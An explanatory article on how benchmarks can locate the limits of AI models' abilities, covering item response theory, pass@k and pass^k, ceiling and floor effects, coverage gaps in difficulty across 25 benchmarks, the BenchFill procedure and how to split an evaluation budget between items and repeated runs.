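# Can benchmarks locate the limits of what an AI model can do? The hardest tasks solved and the easiest tasks failed

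## What is a capability boundary, and how could a test find it?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The result is usually a single score, the share of tasks the model got right. Scores make it easy to compare models and track progress. But they are a poor guide to where a model's abilities end, because many different sets of solved tasks can produce a score of 70%. An alternative is to design the test around the hardest tasks a model can solve and the easiest tasks it fails.

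Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly may have solved the same 70, or they may have as few as 40 in common. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used existing answers to MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, to measure how often two models gave different answers. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. The sets of solved questions differ by less than this, because some of the disagreement is on questions that both models got wrong in different ways. Chance does not explain the disagreement, because the models answered fixed prompts with random sampling switched off.

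Models with similar scores can also differ in how consistently they succeed. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, ran each model eight times. Kimi K3 passed 29% of its attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed almost none on all eight. About two thirds of Gemini 3.8 Flash's score therefore came from tasks it solved on every run, while almost all of Kimi K3's came from tasks it solved on only some runs.

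### Pass rates and difficulty

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A model's pass rate on an item is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Its pass rate can therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and estimating it takes many runs. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, ran each model 40 times on each item, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 for a pass rate of 0.5.

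Difficulty is harder to define because it depends on who is taking the test. Human difficulty is how hard an item is for people, while model difficulty is how hard it is for a particular set of models, which researchers infer from those models' successes and failures. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated model difficulty for six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 models on each, and compared it with human-based indicators such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. Most correlations were weak or absent. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems, but answer length correlated negatively with model difficulty in MMLU-Pro.

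Answer length is only an indirect measure of how well people do on a task. *The Shared Word* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, with three human judgments on each of 200 Dutch word puzzles. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models were clearly related in this test. The open model Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles where all three judgments were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles where all three were wrong, so for a model that strong, human failure did not indicate that a puzzle was near the limit of its ability.

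### The success curve

Once test items have difficulty scores, we can plot a model's pass rate against difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calls this success curve an agent characteristic curve. He gave twelve language models pattern-finding problems whose difficulty he had computed from the search effort needed to solve them, and the models' success fell as difficulty rose. A model's capability boundary in a skill is the range of difficulties over which this curve drops from near 1 to near 0. The usual marker is the difficulty at which the pass rate is 0.5.

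A curve supports predictions that an average score cannot. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. That score can't be used to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

The standard mathematical form for a success curve comes from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, from the record of who solved what. The simplest member is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It makes the chance of success depend on a single quantity, ability minus difficulty:

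P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even. Each logit by which ability exceeds difficulty multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A model of ability 0 passes items of difficulty −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 at rates of about 0.95, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.05.

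Wang and colleagues chose the Rasch model because its difficulties stay comparable across suitable groups of test-takers, apart from a constant shift. A new AI model can therefore be placed on a scale built from older models' results. But the Rasch model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every item has an equally steep curve, which is not true of real items. It also assumes that the curve falls to 0, although an AI model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time.

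Even when the Rasch model holds exactly, a single run can look untidy. Suppose the model of ability 0 attempts each of the five items above once. In an orderly result, it solves the easiest items up to some point and fails everything harder. There are six such results, from no items solved to all five, and their probabilities add up to 0.67. In the remaining third of runs, the model solves at least one item that is harder than one it fails. Most often the two items are neighbours in difficulty. For example, in 9% of runs the only reversal is that the model fails the item at −1 and solves the one at 0. A reader who saw such a result might suspect a gap in the model's abilities when there is none.

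### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It became common in tests of code generation, where a programmer can run many candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where one good result out of several is not enough.

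If p is the pass rate on an item and the attempts are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. With four attempts and a pass rate of 0.5, pass@4 is 0.94 and pass^4 is 0.06. With a pass rate of 0.96, pass@4 is almost exactly 1 and pass^4 is 0.85, so the model still has a 15% chance of failing at least once in four attempts. The same formulas give the following results for the five Rasch items.

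| Difficulty (logits) | Pass rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | below 0.01 |

The model has an even chance of solving an item at least once in four attempts when the item lies about 1.7 logits above its ability, and of solving it all four times when the item lies about 1.7 logits below. These two reasonable definitions of what the model "can do" therefore place its limit more than three logits apart, and more attempts would widen the gap. This is a good reason to mark the boundary at a pass rate of 0.5, which does not move with the number of attempts. Time horizons, which express a model's limit as how long the tasks it completes take humans, usually follow the same convention.

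*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that these formulas don't hold if the attempts share some hidden condition that makes them succeed or fail together. In that case, it finds that pass^k is at least as high as the formula predicts, and usually higher. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the formula must also be applied to each task before averaging, because putting the overall pass rate into it generally gives a different quantity.

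Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its attempts on *FinancialAuditBench*, with eight runs per task. It passed 44% of the tasks every time, failed 13% every time, and had mixed results on the other 43%. If every task had the same 69% pass rate, the model would pass only 5% of them on all eight runs and fail almost none on all eight. If the capability boundary shows up anywhere in this benchmark, it is among the tasks with mixed results.

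### The hardest solved item and the easiest failed item

A test designer can approach the boundary from either side. The hardest solved item is the most difficult one on which testers have seen the model succeed. It shows that the model can succeed at that level, though it may fail the next item of the same difficulty. The easiest failed item is the least difficult one on which testers have seen the model fail. It shows that success is not assured, but not that the model lacks the ability, because a model that passes 99% of the time will still fail eventually.

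Neither result means much without the number of attempts. A model of ability 0 has a 5% chance of solving an item at difficulty 3 on one try, and a 62% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. Its chances of failing an item at difficulty −3 are the same, 5% on one try and 62% at least once in 20. A tester who keeps running more attempts will see the hardest solved item get harder and the easiest failed item get easier, even though the model hasn't changed.

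Whether a failure is surprising also depends on whether difficulty is measured for humans or for models. If a model fails a counting puzzle that any child can do but most models get wrong, the failure is startling on a scale of human difficulty but expected on a scale of model difficulty.

If chance played no part and difficulty had only one dimension, the hardest task a model solved and the easiest task it failed would sit on either side of a single boundary. The psychometrician Louis Guttman described this ideal in 1944, in a paper quoted at length in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998). When the items are sorted from easiest to hardest, each test-taker solves every item up to some point and fails every item after it. With six items, a model might solve the first three and fail the last three. Its boundary then lies between the third item, the hardest it solved, and the fourth,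 the easiest it failed. Guttman proved that right-or-wrong answers fit this pattern exactly when a single quantity can account for them.

Such perfect order would make the boundary harder to measure precisely. Linacre points out in *No non-extreme persons/items*, a help page for software that fits Rasch models, that Guttman's pattern gives the order of items and test-takers but not the distances between them. Those distances have to be estimated from the randomness in the results. Under the Rasch model, items with pass rates of 0.73 and 0.27 are two logits apart, whereas a plain success and a plain failure would fit any distance. Reversals also become more frequent as items get closer in difficulty, so a good test should produce some disorder near the boundary.

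Results from real models also overlap because the models' abilities are uneven. Imagine a model with an ability of 2 in algebra and −2 in reading diagrams. It solves an algebra item of difficulty 1 about 73% of the time and a diagram item of difficulty −1 about 27% of the time. It does better on the harder item, and repeating the test won't change that. A model with an ability of 0 in both skills could get the same overall score on a balanced test. A capability boundary therefore applies to one skill at a time. Repetition helps distinguish the two causes of overlap, because reversals caused by chance fade as the pass rates settle, while those caused by uneven ability remain. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for their 40 attempts.

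The common name for this unevenness is the "jagged frontier". The term comes from a 2023 working paper, published in final form as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The study involved 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4, then a leading model. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with access finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On one complex task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with access were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. Tasks on either side of the frontier could look about equally hard to the people doing them.

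That experiment measured people working with a model, and the model is several generations old. The term has since spread to models working alone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a boundary that includes highly technical tasks but excludes trivial ones. Statisticians have begun to build the same idea into IRT. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model by giving each AI model and each item a position in a shared space. The chance of success then depends on the distance between them as well as on ability and difficulty, so two models with the same overall ability can be strong on different groups of questions.

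### When the test misses the boundary

A test can locate a capability boundary only if the boundary lies within the test's range of difficulty. When nearly every item is too easy for the models being tested, their scores cluster near 100%, a problem called a ceiling effect. Wang and colleagues cite a Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. On the harder SuperGPQA, the same two models' scores differed by more than 20 points.

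This compression follows from the Rasch formula. On the five items used above, a rise in ability from 0 to 2 logits lifts the expected score from 50% to 77%, while an equal rise from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 93% to 99%. A test is saturated when strong models solve nearly all its items and the score no longer separates them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, warns that large gains in capability can look like small gains in score as a test approaches saturation.

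A floor effect is the reverse, in which nearly every item is too hard and scores cluster near zero. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. The human results make it unlikely that the items are faulty, so the test shows that these models fail at things people find easy. It doesn't show how far the models' abilities fall below the difficulty of the items. With only five items for each kind of task, a model with a pass rate of 0.2 on each item would still score zero on a given kind of task about a third of the time.

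## How does the spread of task difficulty limit what a score can show?

Ceiling and floor effects are extreme cases of a more general limit. A benchmark score is an average over items, so it reflects a model's abilities only at the difficulty levels those items cover. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically what such an average can miss, then examines 25 popular benchmarks.

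They place every item on a scale of difficulty, z, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and write a model's success curve as s(z). For a benchmark B with n items at difficulties z₁ to zₙ, the expected score is

S_B = [s(z₁) + … + s(zₙ)] / n

The same model can get very different scores depending on the mix of easy and hard items in a test. Suppose it passes 90% of items in the easier half of the difficulty scale and 30% in the harder half. It scores 60% on a test split evenly between the halves, 78% if four fifths of the items are easy, and 42% if four fifths are hard.

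Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways this can mislead. In a measure mismatch, the benchmark's mix of difficulties differs from the mix the evaluator cares about, so the score gives parts of the curve the wrong weight. In a coverage gap, the benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, so changes in the curve there don't affect the score.

### Mismatch with the intended mix

The target distribution, μ, is the mix of difficulties that matters to the evaluator, such as the mix in a company's actual workload. Sun and colleagues measure a benchmark's mismatch with this target by the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁. This is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to reproduce the target mix, taking the shortest possible moves. On a single scale the shortest moves keep the items in order. If the target is an even spread, the easiest of n items moves to the first of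 n evenly spaced positions, the next easiest to the second, and so on:

W₁ = average of |z₍ᵢ₎ − (i − ½)/n| over i = 1 to n

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the difficulty of the i-th easiest item. A distance of 0.10 means the items would have to move by an average of a tenth of the full scale.

The distance limits how badly a benchmark can distort a comparison between two models. Let Δ(z) be the difference between their pass rates at difficulty z, and let L be the fastest rate at which that difference changes along the scale. If D_B is the average difference on the benchmark and D_μ the average difference under the target, then

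|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L × W₁

The proof pairs each item with the position it would move to. Δ can change by at most L times the distance between the two positions, and averaging over all the pairs gives the bound. If the difference under the target is larger than L × W₁, the benchmark must rank the two models in the right order.

The difficulties of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 are a distance of 0.164 from an even spread. Suppose one model's lead over another grows steadily with difficulty, so that Δ(z) = 0.4z. Under an even spread, the lead averages 0.20. L is 0.4, so the distortion is at most 0.4 × 0.164, or about 0.066, and MATH-500 would show a lead of between 0.13 and 0.27, leaving the ranking unchanged. The ranking could reverse if Δ(z) = 0.4(z − 0.4), meaning the first model does worse on easy items and better on hard ones. Its lead under an even spread is then 0.04, which is less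 than the possible distortion. If the whole mismatch came from items that were too easy, MATH-500 would show this model behind by about 0.026.

Running the items more often doesn't remove this error. With a finite number of runs, the bound includes an extra term for chance, √(2 ln(2/δ) / nk), where k is the number of runs per item and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 500 items, eight runs each and a risk of 5%, this term is about 0.043. More runs shrink this term towards zero but leave the 0.066 unchanged.

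Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread of difficulty is the safest default when nobody knows the right target, as is often the case. Suppose two models differ by 0.2 on average across the scale. If the whole difference lies in the harder half, it is 0.4 there, and a test with 80% of its weight on the easier half shows a difference of only 0.08. An evenly spread test shows 0.2 wherever the difference lies. Only an even spread always preserves the average, because any uneven spread gives too little weight to some part of the scale and, in the worst case, the difference is concentrated there.

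This default depends on the difficulty scale. Stretching one part of the scale changes which tests count as evenly spread, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one scale over another.

### Gaps between neighbouring items

The measure of coverage is the longest stretch of the scale without an item. With the difficulties in order, and 0 and 1 added as end points,

G(B) = the largest value of z₍ⱼ₊₁₎ − z₍ⱼ₎

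The third theorem concerns a model that improves over an interval of difficulty of width w. An evaluator compares its results before and after training, using a statistical test with a fixed rate of false alarms, say 5%. If w is no larger than G(B), no test can be guaranteed to detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, because the whole improvement may lie between two neighbouring items. Pass rates on all the items would then be unchanged, and running them more times would not help detect the improvement. If w is larger than G(B), at least one item must fall inside the interval, and enough runs of that item will reveal the improvement.

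In AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an American school competition, the largest gap in difficulty between neighboring problems is 0.217. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate from 0.2 to 0.9 on tasks in a difficulty range 0.10 wide inside that gap. The model's score would rise by about 7 percentage points on a test with evenly spread difficulty, but it wouldn't rise on AMC23, however many times the evaluator ran each problem.

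In the example, a model improves only within a narrow band of difficulty. That conflicts with the Rasch model, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate the difficulties. Under the Rasch model, a rise in ability increases the pass rate at every difficulty, so enough runs of any item would reveal it. Coverage gaps are a serious problem only if real improvements are limited to a narrower range of difficulties than the Rasch model implies.

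There is some evidence that gains at one level of difficulty carry over to nearby levels. Kordi and colleagues sorted the items in each of six datasets into ten equal groups by how difficult they were for models. They then trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the rest. The gains often reached neighbouring groups but shrank with distance, and some models did worse than before training on items far from the difficulty they had trained on. A real improvement inside a gap is therefore likely to have some effect on the items at its edges, so the usual case is less severe than the theorem's worst case.

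### What 25 benchmarks look like

For 21 of the 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties from 12 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They ran each model up to 32 times per item, with the most runs on the smallest sets. The other four benchmarks consist of agentic tasks, which usually need stronger models. For these they used existing results from 15 to 66 proprietary models, with one run per task.

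Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table gives results for eight of the 25 benchmarks. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which developers often use to monitor training. The number after each name is the year.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
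|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
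| AIME26 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |

HumanEval is the only one of the 25 benchmarks that reaches 0.10 on both measures. Large benchmarks tend to have many items crowded into part of the difficulty scale, while small ones tend to have gaps. On each AIME set, five gaps take up about half of the scale.

Much of this is due to the number of items in each set. If 30 items lay at random between the easiest and the hardest, the largest gap would average about 0.14, close to the figures for the three AIME sets. For 164 items the average would be about 0.035, and HumanEval's gap is nearly five times that. A designer could therefore narrow the gaps in a set like AIME by adding more problems of any kind, but would have to add problems of particular difficulties to HumanEval.

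The estimates are also uncertain because the item difficulties are uncertain. The standard deviation of the largest gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.041, so AIME26, with a gap of 0.119, could lie on either side of the 0.10 threshold. The distances from an even spread are more stable, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.011.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether reducing the mismatch improves rankings. They removed items from the crowded parts of the difficulty range in eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Three of the eight did not change. An uneven spread of difficulty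 can distort a ranking, but it had little effect on most of these benchmarks.

### Filling the gaps with BenchFill

Sun and colleagues propose a procedure called BenchFill for closing coverage gaps. It targets the midpoint of a gap, where one new item shortens the gap most. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of four existing items of about the right difficulty into four new versions. A second model, GPT-5.4, checks the answers. The 12 panel models then attempt the valid versions, and their results are used to estimate each version's difficulty on the original scale. The next round starts from the versions closest to the target. After at most eight rounds, human experts review the closest valid item.

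BenchFill's changes to a problem can be small. In one problem, the solver must find how many white rooks fit on an 8×8 chessboard with six black rooks if rooks may attack only the opposite colour. Its difficulty was 0.864, and the target was 0.885. BenchFill enlarged the board to 9×9 and added a seventh black rook, which raised the difficulty to 0.886.

With three new items per benchmark, BenchFill reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by an average of 32.7% across eight benchmarks. Items placed exactly at the midpoints would have reduced it by 35.1%. A simpler method with the same budget, which rewrote randomly chosen items, reduced it by 17.5%. BenchFill's items were an average of 0.005 from their targets. The true distance is probably somewhat larger, because the same runs were used to choose and measure the items, and some items will have landed close to their targets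 by luck.

A shorter gap is useful only if it lets the benchmark detect improvements it would otherwise miss. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave three models a small amount of extra training, aimed at a gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26, and ran every problem 32 times before and after. None of the original sets showed a statistically significant gain, but all three did after one BenchFill item was added to each, with average scores rising by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

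Almost all of that rise came from the added items. The averages imply that pass rates on the three new items rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, while the average on the original 30 problems rose by about 1 point or less. One item of the right difficulty can reveal a gain that barely changes the score on the rest of the test. But a single item can't show whether the model improved on problems of that difficulty in general or only on problems like that one.

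### More than one kind of difficulty

All three theorems treat a model's pass rate as a function of difficulty alone. This is a fair approximation on some benchmarks. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reliably solve the harder AIME24 problems generally solve the easier ones too. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests why one dimension may be enough for language models. They all learn by predicting internet text, so a single underlying ability may dominate their results across many subjects.

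Other evidence points to several dimensions. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) estimated that results on three leaderboards have an effective dimension between 2.9 and 4.8. Those leaderboards combine different benchmarks, so a single benchmark may have fewer dimensions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of a widely used multiple-choice test, points out that a statistical model that gives each test-taker only one ability can't detect whether that ability is a blend of several.

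Sun and colleagues counted how often a model did worse on an easier item than on a harder one. This happened in 10% of comparisons on AIME24, 26% on the medical test MedQA, and 29% on one set of logic puzzles. Chance accounts for part of the difference, because each AIME problem had 32 runs and each item on the other two benchmarks had only four.

They also tried fitting two and three dimensions of ability on the 15 smaller benchmarks, but only 2 of the 30 attempts met the usual standard for a stable fit. They take this as support for using one dimension, but the support is weak because twelve models provide little information for separating several abilities. Such fits can also fail for a technical reason. Rotating the dimensions leaves the predictions unchanged, so separate runs of the fitting procedure may settle on different rotations of the same solution.

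If tasks require several different skills, the largest gap in difficulty understates how much a benchmark can miss. A model that improves only on geometry problems of difficulty 0.5 won't do any better on an algebra problem of the same difficulty. AIME covers algebra, geometry and number theory, among other topics. If ten of its 30 problems tested geometry and their difficulties were random, the largest gap among those ten would average about 0.31 of their range, more than twice the average for the full set.

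### Difficulty for which models?

The difficulty scale also depends on the models used to build it. Sun and colleagues left out one of their 12 models at a time and estimated the difficulties again. The average correlation between the new and original estimates was at least 0.97 for every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. No single model determines the scale, but the test doesn't show how a different kind of panel would change it. *RIDE* (2025) gives a modest indication. Its difficulty estimates for mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings when they were based on 35 models, and 0.28 when they were based only on models from the Qwen family.

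A panel of models also can't rank items that all its members always solve or always fail. When every model attempts every item equally often, the Rasch estimate of an item's difficulty depends only on its total number of successes. Two items that all 12 models fail on every run therefore get the same estimate, even if a stronger model could solve one easily and the other not at all. Items that the whole panel fails are also the most likely to lie near a new leading model's capability boundary.

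Zhou and colleagues avoid depending on a panel by grading the items directly. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. The levels stay the same when new AI models appear. But they depend on how well the rubrics describe what makes an item hard, and each level covers too broad a range of difficulty to reveal gaps as narrow as those in the table.

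### Beyond the easiest and hardest items

Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark separately, so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest is at 1. Their definition of the largest gap includes the stretches below the easiest item and above the hardest, but the rescaling always makes both zero. The measures therefore describe how well a benchmark covers its own range, but not how wide that range is or whether it includes a given model's boundary.

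Rescaling can make a narrow test look good. Zhou and colleagues found that three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) cover only a narrow range of the demand they are meant to test. Rescaling would stretch that range to run from 0 to 1.

Rescaling difficulties to run from 0 to 1 can also penalise a wider test. Suppose a benchmark has items spread evenly from −2 to 2 logits, and its designers add one hard item at 6. After rescaling, all the old items lie between 0 and 0.5. The distance from an even spread rises from almost 0 to about 0.25, and the largest gap between neighbouring items becomes 0.5. Deleting the hard item would restore nearly perfect results on both measures, but the benchmark would then cover half the range in logits.

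For the strongest models, a benchmark's lack of harder tasks matters more than gaps in difficulty between its existing tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, reports near-perfect accuracy for the top models on AIME 2024 and 2025. In July 2026, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a harder contest, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The limits of such models lie above the hardest AIME problems, so adding problems of intermediate difficulty wouldn't help locate them.

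There were few problems at the upper end of the difficulty range even before models reached that level. When GPT-5 was among the leading models, the research organisation Epoch AI grouped competition problems by a human rating of difficulty. Models already scored above 95% on problems with lower ratings. GPT-5 had the top score on problems rated 6, at 69%, but the results included only four AIME problems with that rating. Epoch AI had to take 15 more problems of similar difficulty from another competition.

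Putting many benchmarks on a common scale would show the difficulty at which each one stops. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together to compare models that never took the same test. A forum post, *a benchmark is a sensor*, uses a similar scale to calculate how precisely a score on each benchmark determines a model's overall capability. Both methods describe each benchmark as a whole and don't show the gaps in difficulty between its items. Placing individual items on a common scale would let us compare a gap between two AIME problems with the distance from the hardest AIME problem to the limit of a model that solves them all.

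## How should a fixed budget be split between breadth and depth?

Running a model on an item costs money, and so does having an expert write and check a new item. An evaluator with a fixed budget must therefore divide it among the number of skills a test covers, the number of difficulty levels within each skill, and the number of times the model attempts each item. The best split depends on whether the evaluator wants a precise estimate of the model's average score or of its capability boundary.

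### New items or more repeats

Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random from a large pool and runs the model K times on each. The result on one item can differ from the pool's average for two reasons. The item may be easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of Var(p), where p is the item's pass rate. The K runs also give only an estimate of p. One run has a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of K runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. Adding the two contributions and averaging over n independent items gives

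Var(score) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

where E means the average over the pool. The total number of runs is nK. If that total is fixed, the second term is the same for every split, and only more items can reduce the first. For an average score, a new item is therefore always worth more than another run of an old one, as long as new items are free.

Take a budget of 4,000 runs and a pool whose pass rates p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Var(p) is then 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6.

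| Items | Runs per item | Standard error of the mean score | Standard error of one item's pass rate, if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.8 points | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.1 points | 0.25 |
| 100 | 40 | 3.0 points | 0.08 |

Running 100 items 40 times each, instead of 4,000 items once, makes the average almost four times less precise, but it shows which items the model solves reliably, which single runs can't. Suppose one model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, while another has a pass rate of 0.5 on every item. Both score about 50% on a single pass, and without difficulty labels the results can't be used to tell them apart. With four runs per item, the second model has a mix of passes and failures on about 88% of the items, and the first has none.

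Repeats matter less when the items have trustworthy difficulty estimates. Ten items of equal difficulty, run once each, locate the success curve as well as one item run ten times, and in practice they do better, because an error in the one item's difficulty estimate would shift the whole result. Repeats are necessary for claims about particular items, such as the hardest one solved or the easiest one failed.

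### How much repeats help in practice

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated both terms of the formula for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs under each of two prompts. For the median model, E[p(1 − p)] was about a third of Var(p). At that ratio, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% compared with a single run, versus 42% in the evenly spread pool above.

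Results on the programming problems varied little between runs. On about 80% of them, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. The models ran at a setting that allows little randomness, and repeats could be more useful at a higher setting. Results varied more in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. *AgentLens* ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. GLM-5.1 was chosen because it is a mid-range model that would expose this kind of variation.

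A common mistake is to treat repeated runs as independent, as if 99 problems run five times were 495 different problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that this makes the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting results on new problems. For an evaluator who cares only about those 99 problems, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because Var(p)/n drops out of the correct formula. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

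New items are rarely free. If an item costs c to create and a run costs r, a budget of B pays for n = B/(c + Kr) items. Putting this into the variance formula and minimising over K gives

K = √( (E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)) × (c / r) )

If an item costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per item is about five for the programming problems and 14 for the evenly spread pool. The exact number isn't critical. If a programming problem cost only as much as 10 runs, using five runs would widen the interval by only 9%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item, because a single run of each can't separate the two sources of variance.

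### Dividing 1,000 items among skills and difficulties

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 items and wants to cover 20 skills at five levels of difficulty. That leaves ten items for each of the 100 combinations. If the model's pass rate were 0.5 everywhere and it attempted each item once, the standard error for each combination would be 16 percentage points. The model would score 20% or lower on five or six of the 100 combinations by chance alone.

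Fitting one success curve to all 50 items in a skill gives a more useful result. Under the Rasch model with known difficulties, the standard error of the boundary is 1/√(Σp(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success on each run and the sum covers all runs. If the five levels are two logits apart and the middle one matches the model's ability, the standard error is 0.45 logits. Running every item four times would halve it to 0.22 logits but require four times as many runs. Using the original number of runs on five skills instead of 20 would also halve it, but would leave 15 skills untested.

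The number of difficulty levels involves a similar choice. In this example, the 20 items at the easiest and hardest levels supply only 7% of the information about the boundary. An evaluator who already knew roughly where the boundary was could drop them and lose little information. For a new model, including them reduces the risk of missing the boundary altogether. Spreading the 50 items evenly over the same range, instead of grouping them at five levels, would keep about the same precision and avoid large coverage gaps.

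### Does one number describe a model's abilities?

Early broad tests of language models prioritized the number of tasks. BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark from 2022, had more than 200 tasks, and HELM, a Stanford project from the same year, compared models across dozens of scenarios. Whether testing so many tasks requires locating many separate limits depends on how closely a model's abilities are correlated.

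The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a single number is a good approximation. It applies the method of Ho and colleagues, who model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope of the curve. The method places a model's limit where capability equals difficulty and the expected score is 50%. In the original paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. WinoGrande, a commonsense test, fixes the scale with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula gives GPT-5 an expected score of 93% on it.

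This limit applies to whole benchmarks, so a score of 50% doesn't imply that any item has a pass rate of 0.5. The scale is also least certain at the top. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

A single number per model nevertheless fits the data well. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between those in different categories.

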